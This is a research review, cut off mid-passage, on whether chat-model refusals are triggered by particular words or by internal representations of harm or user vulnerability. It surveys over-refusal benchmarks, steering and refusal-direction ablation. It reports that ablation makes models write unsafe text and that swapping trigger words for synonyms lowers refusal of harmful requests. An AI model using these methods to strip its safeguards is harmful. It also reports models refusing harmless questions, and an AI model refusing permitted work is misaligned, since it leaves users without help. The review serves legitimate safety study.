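# Is Refusal Triggered by Lexical Cues or by an Internal Representation of User Vulnerability?

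## How refusal is studied inside a model

A refusal is a response in which a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, declines to do what the user asked. Developers train their models to refuse requests that could lead to harm, and models also decline when a request is too vague or calls for an ability they lack. In an explicit refusal, the model says that it is declining ("I can't help with that"). A non-answer gives no substantive help, whether or not the model says so. An example is a few lines of reassurance in reply to a factual question. Models also refuse or sidestep harmless questions, a fault that researchers call over-refusal.

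There are several accounts of what sets a refusal off. Take one question, put to a model in three ways:

- How long can a healthy adult go without food?
- How long can a healthy adult go without food? bomb
- I'm fifteen and I haven't eaten since Sunday. How long can a healthy adult go without food?

Adding the word "bomb" does not change what the user wants to know. The fifteen-year-old's version contains no alarming words, but most readers would worry about the writer.

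The word view holds that refusal depends on lexical cues, which are words or stock phrases that make the model more or less likely to refuse, whether or not they change what is being requested. The harm view holds that refusal depends on a harm representation, a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracks whether the request would cause harm. The user view holds that the model forms a user representation, a pattern that tracks a trait or state of the person asking, and that refusal depends on user vulnerability. Crisis, youth and illness count as vulnerabilities because they make a given answer more dangerous to that user. The three views, in their pure forms, predict different replies.

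| | Plain question | With "bomb" | From the fifteen-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word view | answer | refusal more likely | answer |
| Harm view | answer | answer | refusal more likely, if harm to the asker counts |
| User view | answer | answer | refusal or non-answer more likely |

The harm view and the user view are hard to tell apart on the fifteen-year-old's question. A model could refuse because the answer might hurt someone, in this case the person asking, without keeping a lasting representation of that person. Changing the subject would help separate the two views. If the fifteen-year-old then asks about a train timetable, the request is harmless, so a harm representation should become inactive, while a user representation should persist and affect the model's responses again when the conversation returns to food.

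Danger to others also differs from danger to the user. Refusing to tell someone how to build a bomb protects the people they may threaten. The fifteen-year-old is the one at risk, and a refusal could leave them worse off. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) argues similarly that refusing to engage with people who tell a chat model they are thinking of suicide can itself be a safety failure. The everyday word "harm" covers both kinds of danger. Much of the dispute between the harm view and the user view depends on whether a model has one internal pattern for both, which is an empirical question.

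### A word can act through a representation

Lexical cues and internal representations are compatible explanations of refusal, because the first term describes which part of the input matters and the second describes a mechanism. A model can react to a word only through the numbers it computes from that word, so every lexical effect passes through some internal state.

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) appended a harm word, such as *bomb* or *illegal*, to each of 96 prompts, and a neutral word of the same length, such as *garden* or *compass*, to a matched copy. They then compared the model's internal state just before it replied to each version. Different harm words shifted that state in largely the same direction. Across eight models, subtracting a shift of this kind removed between 41 and 92 per cent of the extra refusal caused by an inserted harm word.

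In Qwen3.5-4B, the model studied most closely, a word with no bearing on the request triggered refusal through an internal representation. The internal difference at the word's own position was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. The push toward refusal that different trigger words shared appeared later, at the end of the prompt, and late layers of the network produced most of it.

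So finding a representation does not refute the word view, nor does a word effect rule out the other two. The views differ on what the representation tracks when the wording is held as nearly fixed as possible. For example, changing "I haven't eaten since Sunday" to "I haven't eaten meat since Sunday" removes the danger by adding one innocuous word. Researchers call two prompts that differ in a single factor a minimal pair. If the model refuses one of these prompts and answers the other, the difference is hard to explain with a list of alarming words.

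### The instruments

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all chat models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Every layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is the residual stream, and its values at a given point are the activations that most of this research examines. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the process as

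$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

where $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. The attention step (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small network inside the layer, then works on each token separately. Studies of refusal mostly look at the last few tokens before the reply begins, since the model computes the first word of its reply from the final one. By that point the vector can hold information from anywhere in the prompt.

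**Difference in means.** Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the activations within each set, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

The refusal direction is the vector along which refused and answered requests differ on average. If the harmful prompts average $(5, 1)$ and the harmless ones $(1, 1)$, then $r = (4, 0)$. By itself, $r$ does not show that single prompts fall cleanly on either side or that the model uses the difference. It also reflects every other way the two sets differ on average. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3-1.7B, where the refusals came from lack of knowledge, not safety concerns. The raw difference in means reflected the questions' topics and how current they were, while a trained classifier mainly picked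 up the wording with which refusals open.

**Linear probes.** A linear probe is a classifier trained to read a property from activations $h$:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If a probe trained on the activations of prompts by teenagers and by adults sorts new prompts correctly, the writer's age is decodable from the activations. The probe may still have learnt something shallow. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) warns that a probe can score well by memorising which words it has seen, and describes control tasks, which give words random labels, as a check on this. Another check is the text-only floor, the accuracy that a classifier reaches from the words alone.

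Even when a probe correctly detects information inside a model, the model may not use that information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied a small transformer that processes nested brackets. Probes could decode three variables from it, but only one, the bracket on top of the stack, affected its performance. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a 9-billion-parameter chat model, Gemma-2-9B, as it judged statements true or false. They split a truth probe into small components and removed some of them from the model's activations. Removing components that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent.

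A model can also use information that probes barely detect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations between images changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. This result casts doubt on the view in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) that decodability is necessary, though not sufficient, for a causal role. A failed probe for user vulnerability would therefore be weak evidence that a model ignores it.

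**Sparse autoencoders.** A probe finds only the property its trainer thought to label. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It rebuilds each activation vector from a large stock of learned directions, using few of them at a time:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one SAE feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active; ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training penalises the error in $\hat{x}$ and the total activity of the features, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge,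 and others to deception or dangerous content.

Researchers guess a feature's label from the text that activates it. Templeton and colleagues trust a label only if the concept is present when the feature is active and changing the feature changes behaviour in the way the label suggests. They also caution against concluding much from a feature's existence alone. A feature for suicidal users, for example, would be only a candidate for the user representation until someone tested the effect of changing it.

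Researchers intervene on a model's activations to test what causes refusal. In steering, they add a vector $v$ to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and see whether behaviour changes. In the complementary test, they remove the component of the activations along the vector, $h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length one. For example, with $\hat{v} = (1, 0)$ and $h = (4, 2)$, adding $3\hat{v}$ gives $(7, 2)$ and removal gives $(0, 2)$. Any large enough disturbance can disrupt a model's behaviour, so careful studies repeat the test with random vectors of the same size. If only the chosen vector changes refusal, then it has a causal effect on refusal, but this doesn't show what the vector represents.

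### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues combined difference in means with steering in 2024, and most later work on refusal builds on their result. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They drew harmful instructions from four collections of misuse requests and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They used 128 prompts of each kind to compute the directions and 32 of each kind to choose among them.

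A difference in means can be computed at every layer for every token between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, so each model yielded many candidates. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that did most to reduce refusal when they removed it and to cause refusal when they added it, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

They then measured the effect on new prompts. Without the intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the chosen direction at every layer and token lowered refusal rates and led the models to produce unsafe text. General ability barely changed, although the largest model in each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Goel and colleagues have since repeated the measurement with a control. Removing a direction of this type cut refusal of harmful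 requests from 95 to 12 per cent in Phi-4-mini and from 87 to 2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a random direction left the rates at 94 and 89 per cent.

Adding the direction made models refuse ordinary requests from Alpaca. When Gemma 7B was asked for three physical benefits of yoga, it refused, and its output included the reason that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The example is suggestive because the refusal came with a claim about danger.

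Arditi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and used a second model to judge whether the text was unsafe. The phrase matching works for explicit refusals but would miss a warm, evasive non-answer of the sort a distressed user might get. Their 2024 result is therefore best supported for explicit refusals, which matter least to the view that an internal representation of user vulnerability triggers refusal.

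### One direction or several

Later work has weakened the claim in the 2024 paper's title that a single direction controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, they found regions of up to five dimensions, which they call concept cones, in which every direction controls refusal. They also showed that two directions at right angles to each other are not necessarily separate mechanisms, because removing one often weakened the other in later layers. Several directions passed a stricter test, which required that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged. In Gemma 2 2B, refusal fell further as they removed more of these directions together.

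There are also different kinds of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a human being. The directions were clearly related but far from identical, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). Adding any of them had a similar effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The style of refusal varied with the direction, from moral disapproval to terse confusion.

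Joad and colleagues describe this as a single control knob. That may be right, but at the strengths they report, most refusal rates are close to 100 per cent, so any differences between directions would be hard to see. Removing directions gave less uniform results. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 per cent for categories such as unsupported or incomplete requests. Their sparse autoencoder (SAE) analysis offers a way to reconcile the two results. A small core of features was active across all the categories, while many others were specific to particular topics or styles.

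Two further studies support the idea that a direction can shape how a model refuses. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B questions about its system prompt that it already refused to answer, and added a direction derived from harmful requests. The model still refused, but its use of words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With a random direction, the rate was about 1 to 2. The size of the effect is a rough estimate because each setting had only ten prompts, but all ten showed the effect at the highest strength. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found separate directions for refusals due to ignorance and refusals for safety. Adding either direction generally made models refuse more, with a strong effect in Llama models and a weak one in Gemma, and which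 direction was added affected the reason the model gave.

The single direction has held up well as a way to control refusal, but less well as a description of it. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the direction reported in 2024 is a mixture of components aligned with different categories. They also cite evidence from Zhao and colleagues that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

### Control does not reveal the trigger

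Removing the refusal direction from a model's activations suppresses refusal, and adding it induces refusal, but neither test shows what normally activates the direction. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that its meaning "remains unclear" and that it could represent "harm" or "danger" or have no simple interpretation.

The method could not have settled whether lexical cues or a representation of user vulnerability triggers refusal. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in vocabulary, in how much damage an answer could do, and in what one might infer about the person asking, and the difference in means mixes all of these. Selecting the candidate vector with the strongest effect on refusal probably also favours one close to the model's decision to refuse, whatever information that decision depends on.

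Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, place the refusal direction in the middle of a three-stage process: the model detects harmful content, a signal gathers along the refusal direction, and late layers turn that signal into a reply. They interfered with the last stage by adding a vector for a compliant persona, which represented the model's own character rather than the user. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97 to 2 per cent, though more than half of the resulting replies were incoherent. Removing the vector again at a late layer brought refusal back to 97 per cent, so a refusal signal can form without reaching the reply.

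Quite different features in a model's early layers seem able to contribute to the refusal direction. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) calculated how sensitive the refusal direction is to activations in these layers, to identify which features contribute to it on a given prompt. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential was a "sexual content" feature. This looks more like a topic than a forbidden word or a judgement that a hug would hurt anyone, which none of the three views quite predicts.

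The refusal direction can also affect how models respond to people in distress. Goel and colleagues built theirs from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, excluding everything about suicide and self-harm. Removing it still nearly eliminated explicit refusals of people who disclosed suicidal thoughts, in both models they tested. As Goel and colleagues acknowledge, this does not establish that the models mistook the disclosures for harmful requests, because the word "suicide" or a representation of a person in crisis could also have moved the activations along the direction.

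To find what triggers a refusal, an experimenter has to change one factor in the prompt and trace its effects through the model. For the fifteen-year-old's question, the experimenter would check whether activity along the refusal direction is higher for "haven't eaten" than for "haven't eaten meat", and identify which earlier features account for the difference. The next step is to run the "haven't eaten" prompt with those features fixed at their values from the "haven't eaten meat" prompt, and see whether the model answers.

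## The case that words trigger refusal

If a single irrelevant word can make a model refuse a request it would otherwise answer, and a harmless synonym can make it answer one it would otherwise refuse, then wording itself affects refusal, whatever else the model tracks. There is evidence for both effects, though how much of it concerns wording alone is debatable.

### Harmless questions in alarming words

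The view that words trigger refusal grew out of work on over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that use words similar to those in unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions as contrasts. For example, a question about how to "kill a Python process" is contrasted with one about how to kill a person. The largest Llama 2 chat model, with Meta's original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), fully refused 38 per cent of the safe questions and partly refused another 22 per cent.

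Röttger and colleagues blamed "lexical overfitting", in which a model learns a crude rule such as "refuse if you see *killing*" instead of working out what the question means. They suspected that such words had mostly appeared in harmful requests during safety training, but could not check because Meta had not published the training data.

Some of the failures don't fit a crude keyword rule. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts such as video games, although it mostly recognised the context. When asked how to kill someone in Call of Duty, it declined to advise on killing "whether in a video game or in real life". Removing the system prompt also cut full refusals from 38 to 14 per cent on the same questions.

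XSTest soon became easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a larger and harder test, *OR-Bench*, by having a language model write harmful requests and then rewrite each one into five harmless ones. They kept the 80,000 rewrites that a majority of three other models classified as safe, and made a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused. Llama-3-70B, which answered nearly all of XSTest, refused 38 per cent of this subset. Across 32 models, those that refused a larger share of harmful requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Refusing prompts that contain certain words would produce that pattern, but so would refusing prompts whose estimated harm exceeds a low threshold.

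The gap between the two tests persists. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) reports that six production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of XSTest and 6 to 33 per cent of the hard OR-Bench set in August 2026. For Claude Opus 5, a separate input classifier blocked a further 17 per cent of the hard set. A user would see those blocks as refusals, but they came from outside the chat model.

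Benchmarks like these show that models refuse harmless requests that look harmful. They cannot measure how much any one word contributes, because their prompts differ in many ways.

### Adding or replacing one word

Zhang and colleagues changed one word at a time. They tested eight open-weight models: five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-E2B and Phi-4-mini. Each model answered each prompt ten times. A separate model labelled a reply as a refusal if the assistant said it could not or would not do the task, so the results cover only explicit refusals.

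In the insertion test, they added one unrelated harm word from a list of 99 to harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B refused only some of the time (39 per cent on average). In a separate chat, they asked the model to name the word that had slipped in by accident. Even among prompts where the model named that word with a probability above 90 per cent, refusal rose by 31 percentage points with the word at the start, 19 with it in the middle and 33 with it at the end.

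Adding a harm word to the end of a request raised refusal by 10 to 49 points on the 130 requests shared by all eight models. The smallest Qwen model showed the smallest rise and the largest Qwen model the largest, so scale did not remove the effect within that family. The models already refused these harmful requests some of the time, which makes a small effect easiest to detect.

The replacement test used harmless prompts from the hard OR-Bench set that a model had refused. Zhang and colleagues deleted each word in turn to find the one whose deletion moved the model's internal state furthest from refusal, then replaced that word with a synonym without harmful associations. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing a word that hardly affected the internal state changed refusal by at most 2 points, which they could not distinguish from no change.

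This result depends on the synonyms preserving each prompt's meaning. A language model proposed them, and two other models judged whether the rewritten prompts still asked for the same thing. GPT-6 Luna accepted 61 per cent and Claude Haiku 5.5 accepted 79 per cent. Among the rewrites that both accepted, refusal fell by 2 to 16 points, which is the better estimate of the effect of wording alone. That is well below the headline figure in the most sensitive models, but still larger than the effect of replacing an unimportant word.

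By comparison, deleting a whole phrase such as "without getting caught" lowered refusal by 4 to 50 points, although the effect in Llama was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Both judges rejected about nine in ten of these edits because the edited request no longer asked for the same thing. Larger changes in meaning therefore went with larger changes in refusal, as expected under the harm view.

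### What different harm words have in common

A list of words that each trigger refusal in their own way would be a weak theory. The stronger version of the word view holds that many words act through one shared internal change. To measure it, Zhang and colleagues used the 96 prompts and matched harm and neutral words described earlier. They combined every prompt with each of 24 word pairs and, for prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, subtracted the model's state after the neutral word from its state after the harm word:

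$$D_{pw} = h^{H}_{pw} - h^{N}_{pw}$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions have in common, including the request itself and the oddity of a stray word at the end. The next step splits the difference into four parts:

$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average shift over all prompts and words. $A_p$ is the extra shift typical of prompt $p$, $B_w$ is the extra shift typical of word $w$, and $I_{pw}$ is the remainder specific to that word in that prompt. Zhang and colleagues call this way of isolating $\mu$ "crossed differencing".

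Suppose the shifts were single numbers, and "bomb" moved the first of two prompts by 6 and the second by 2, while "illegal" moved both by 2. The overall average is 3. The first prompt averages 4, so $A = 1$, and "bomb" also averages 4, so $B = 1$. The overall average, $A$ and $B$ add up to 5, so $I = 1$ accounts for the rest of the observed 6. In the experiment, each term is a vector of the same length as the model's activations.

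In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared part accounted for 30 per cent of the squared size of the shifts, the prompt part for 32 per cent, the word part for 15 per cent and the remainder for 23 per cent. What the harm words had in common mattered more than which word was used, which favours a single mechanism over many separate triggers. But the prompt part and the remainder together made up 55 per cent, so the model's reaction to a word depended heavily on the request around it.

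For 21 of the 24 words, the average shift pointed in nearly the same direction as $\mu$, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.96. The exceptions were *rifle*, *bomb* and *grenade*, which also had the weakest effect on refusal, even though they are among the most obvious alarm words.

Because an average can reflect quirks of its examples, Zhang and colleagues estimated $\mu$ from some prompts and words and tested it on others (cross-fitting). Among unseen combinations, 95 per cent shifted in the expected direction. Larger shifts along $\mu$ went with larger rises in refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.65 after they removed the average effects of each prompt and each word. With a separate direction for each of the eight models, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.77, and each was higher than those for at least 997 of 1,000 random directions.

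This direction comes from a more controlled comparison than the 2024 refusal direction, which mixes every difference between harmful and harmless requests. Both prompts in each pair contain the same request, so any difference between them comes from the added word, though it may still come from what that word means.

### Changing the dose

If the shared shift causes refusal, adding it without a harm word should make a model refuse more, and larger amounts should have larger effects. Zhang and colleagues steered the models by adding multiples of the average shift at the last two tokens before the reply.

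Adding 1.5 times the shift raised refusal of the original prompts by 4 to 39 points, although they contained no added word. Subtracting the same amount lowered refusal of prompts with an added harm word by 9 to 28 points. Half the amount had a smaller effect in the same direction in every model.

Random vectors of the same length as $\mu$ changed refusal by at most 2 points. But a random vector may disturb the model less than $\mu$ does, so a stricter control scaled random vectors up until they changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as $\mu$ did, which took 1.7 to 4.7 times the dose. They still affected refusal less than $\mu$ in all eight models. In Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller dose of $\mu$ also changed the share of replies that gave substantive help by 7 to 8 points, so the direction affects more than whether the model opens with an apology.

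The shared shift is a cause of refusal, but it may not be the main one. Qwen3.5-4B refused 89 per cent of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Subtracting three times the average shift, the largest amount tested, lowered that rate by 21.5 points, to about two thirds. The same subtraction lowered refusal of OR-Bench's harmful prompts by only 4 points, from 99 per cent. The intervention was applied to only two tokens in one layer, and a broader one might have lowered refusal further.

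### Ranking a vocabulary

Zhang and colleagues then used the direction to score 71,583 words. They appended each word to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse and measured how far it moved the model's state along the direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes scored highest, while the lowest-scoring words moved the state away from refusal. The order was stable, with a correlation of 0.95 between rankings from two separate halves of the prompts.

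The ranking predicted behaviour on new prompts. For each model, the team chose 40 words from across the ranking and appended them to prompts that the model refused about half the time. In Qwen3.5-4B, words from the lowest 1 per cent lowered refusal by 16.5 points and words from the highest 1 per cent raised it by 36.7, and refusal rose steadily for the words in between. In the other seven models, the gap in refusal between the top and bottom words was 32 to 71 points.

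Words that the team guessed would lower refusal did much worse. Before building the ranking, the team had chosen 24 words, in six groups, that suggest a legitimate purpose, such as education or professional work. No group reliably lowered refusal. If refusal depended on the purpose of a request, these words should arguably have lowered it somewhat, although an isolated word at the end of a prompt is a poor way to state a purpose.

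The ranking depends partly on the prompts used to build it. Zhang and colleagues built a second ranking from 40 innocuous prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refuses, and it correlated only 0.32 with the first. *Hack* fell from the 99th percentile to the 49th, and *bomb* from the 97th to the 70th. The second ranking predicted refusal less well on prompts near the boundary (0.55 against 0.92), so it deserves less weight, but the difference suggests that a word's effect depends on the kind of request it appears in. Still, the word's identity matters a good deal on average. Within the second ranking, a simple regression could predict much of a word's score from its input embedding, the vector the model assigns to a word before processing any context (a correlation of 0.78).

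Word rankings also differ between models. The other seven models' rankings correlated with Qwen3.5-4B's at 0.36 to 0.76, although 60 words were in the top 1 per cent for all eight.

In a last test, Zhang and colleagues took harmful requests that the models refused and replaced the word that contributed most to the shift. Refusal fell by 8 to 23 points overall, and by 1 to 10 points among rewrites that both judges accepted as the same request. This counts against a pure harm view, since a request for the same harmful thing should get the same refusal however the user words it. The test also shows that word and harm are hard to separate. Any synonym for *bomb*, for example, still suggests harm, and for a quarter of these requests the drafting model found no synonym without a harmful association.

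### How training could link harmless wording to refusal

Safety training typically pairs harmful requests with refusals. These requests also contain plenty of harmless material, and the pairs don't mark which part justified the refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also learn to refuse the harmless material.

They used GPT-4o to strip the harmful intent from each training request and keep everything else. A request about breaking into a locked filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They kept a stripped request only if GPT-4o would answer it, and called the requests they kept refusal triggers. GPT-4o then rephrased each trigger at three increasing distances from the original. The nearest version used different words for the same objects and actions, the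 next could drop one object or action, and the furthest could drop several. The filing cabinet request ended up as a question about "how to safely obtain documents from an office environment".

Xue and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 that had already been modified to rarely refuse, and measured refusal before and after. The table gives the percentage of these harmless requests that the model refused.

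| Request | Before training | After training on refusals only | After training on refusals (20% weight) and helpful answers (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| Up to one element dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Several elements dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The model had learnt to refuse harmless requests that resembled its harmful training examples, and refused them less as the resemblance weakened. After training, a Llama 2 model's refusal rate similarly fell from 67 to 32 per cent as the resemblance weakened. The model showed the same pattern before this training, with a fall from 22 to 3 per cent, so its earlier safety training may already have created some of these links.

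In both models, rewording a trigger while keeping its content made almost no difference. The large drop came from removing objects and actions from the request. Refusal therefore seems to be linked more to subject matter than to particular words. But the reworded versions kept many of the original nouns, including "filing cabinet", so the experiment does not fully separate subject matter from wording.

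If training on refusals creates the links between triggers and refusal, then training on helpful answers to the same triggers should weaken them. Xue and colleagues tested this by replacing about 22,000 ordinary instructions in the training mix with 248 triggers and helpful replies. The Llama 3 model's refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell from nearly 100 to 59 per cent, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 1 to 8 per cent on one benchmark.

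With the ordinary instructions, the same model had refused 96 per cent of a set of grade-school maths problems, which involve nothing like theft. Such crude training probably exaggerates the effect. It shows one way that harmless material can become linked to refusal, but not that commercial models acquired their links this way. Kim and Kim (2026) add in *Refuse without Refusal* that stock refusal statements in the training data make models rely more on superficial cues. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments shows that safety training created the shared direction.

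### Did the word change the request?

The model may have understood the altered prompt as a different request, which is the clearest challenge to the insertion results. Zhang and colleagues appended ten of the highest-scoring words from their second ranking, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to 20 innocuous prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. Refusal was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. In 98.6 per cent of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. If a request for a dinner recipe ends with a pornographic term and the model takes it as a request for something pornographic, the model is responding to a meaning, even though the user didn't intend that meaning.

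The model's ability to pick out stray words does not answer this objection. It identified them in a separate chat, when asked to look for an accident, and may not ignore them when it answers a request. But the 98.6 per cent figure comes from ten extreme words and one model, and it describes what the replies contained, which may not be what caused the refusals. The objection is also weak against the synonym test, where two judges agreed that the request had stayed the same and replacing the word still reduced refusal by up to 16 points.

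The push toward refusal arises late in the network and at the end of the prompt, after many layers in which the network could combine the word with the rest of the prompt. This timing also points away from a simple word detector. In Qwen3.5-4B, the MLPs contributed 73 per cent of the push. The model attended no more to a harm word than to the neutral one, which counts against the most direct mechanism, extra attention to alarming words. Attention that read directly from the word contributed about 1 per cent of the shift.

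Some safe and unsafe XSTest questions share the word *kill*, so a detector for that word would do no better than chance at telling them apart. Zhang and colleagues report that their direction separates safe questions from unsafe ones well. Given one of each at random, the position along the direction would identify the unsafe question between 94 and 99.8 per cent of the time. This makes it plausible that an irrelevant harm word triggers refusal by falsely raising an internal estimate of harm. The word would then still be the trigger, and the harm view would describe how it acts.

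It is uncertain how far these findings extend to the most capable models. The largest model in the study had 27 billion parameters, every prompt was in English, and the detailed layer analysis covered only Qwen3.5-4B. The low XSTest refusal rates of current production models suggest that developers have dealt with the most obvious cases. Anyone with ordinary access to a commercial model could run the insertion and synonym tests on it, since they need only the model's replies.

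None of these experiments varied who was asking, but they affect how to interpret a refusal to answer the fifteen-year-old who hasn't eaten since Sunday. Although that question contains no alarming words, the refusal triggers show that ordinary phrases can also become linked to refusal if they often appear in training requests that the model learns to refuse. Words could therefore still explain a refusal. A better test would replace "I'm fifteen" with "I'm in tenth grade" and "I haven't eaten" with "my last meal was", which keeps the danger but removes the familiar phrases. If the model still refused as often, a link to those phrases could not explain the refusals.

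## The case that refusal responds to the harm in the request

According to the harm view, a model refuses because answering would cause harm, which it can infer from the request without representing the user. The word-insertion results are compatible with this view if a stray word such as *bomb* triggers refusal by raising the model's internal estimate of harm. For the view to hold, that estimate would have to be separate from the decision to refuse, rather than the refusal direction under another name, and changing it would have to change what the model does.

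Behavioural evidence alone gives the view some support. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) sorted prompts by harm and by wording in a pre-registered comparison on one small model, with 120 prompts per group. The model refused every harmful prompt, with or without alarming words. But it also refused 59 per cent of benign prompts that sounded alarming, against 8 per cent of plain benign ones. This gap probably overstates the effect of wording, because the two benign groups came from different datasets.

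### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Software wraps each message to a chat model in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models refused harmful requests much less often without the tokens that follow the message. Those tokens are the same for every request, so they carry no information about harm themselves, yet refusal seemed to form at their positions.

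The team therefore compared activations at the last token of the user's message (the instruction token) and the last token before the reply (the template token). The model has processed the whole request by either point.

At each point, the activations for harmful requests that the model refused formed one cluster, and those for harmless requests that it answered formed another. Because the harmful requests were also the refused ones, these clusters alone cannot show whether the model groups requests by harm or by whether it will refuse them. To distinguish the two, the team checked which cluster was closer to each harmful request that the model answered and each harmless request that it refused.

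| Exception | Closer cluster at the instruction token | Closer cluster at the template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answered | harmful, refused | harmless, answered |
| Harmless request that the model refused | harmless, answered | harmful, refused |

Prompts grouped by harm at the instruction token and by what the model did next at the template token. None of the prompts used jailbreaks (wording designed to get around safety training). The team also examined neighbouring tokens, but the instruction token was the only one where both kinds of exception grouped by harm in every model.

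The blog version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges another possible explanation for the pattern at the template token. Activations there may also track harm, and the model may have misclassified these prompts. If it misclassified a harmless request as harmful, it would refuse the request, and the activations would cluster with those of harmful requests. Clustering cannot rule this out, which is why the steering experiments described below matter.

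The result at the instruction token also has a problem. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, point out that Zhao and colleagues decided which requests counted as answered for this result by running the models without the closing template tokens. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this, the models mostly became incoherent instead of compliant. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as answered rose from 39 to 226, but the share the model had really complied with fell from 88 to 10 per cent. Many of the supposed exceptions were therefore requests the model would normally refuse, which would be expected to lie near the refused cluster.

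Mishra and colleagues then tested the split in a way that avoids this problem. They labelled replies with the full template in place, used 15 open models, and looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. For models $A$ and $B$, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that $A$'s internal score is higher on a prompt that $A$ refused than on one that $A$ answered, counting only the prompts where the two models disagree. Their statistic is

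$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

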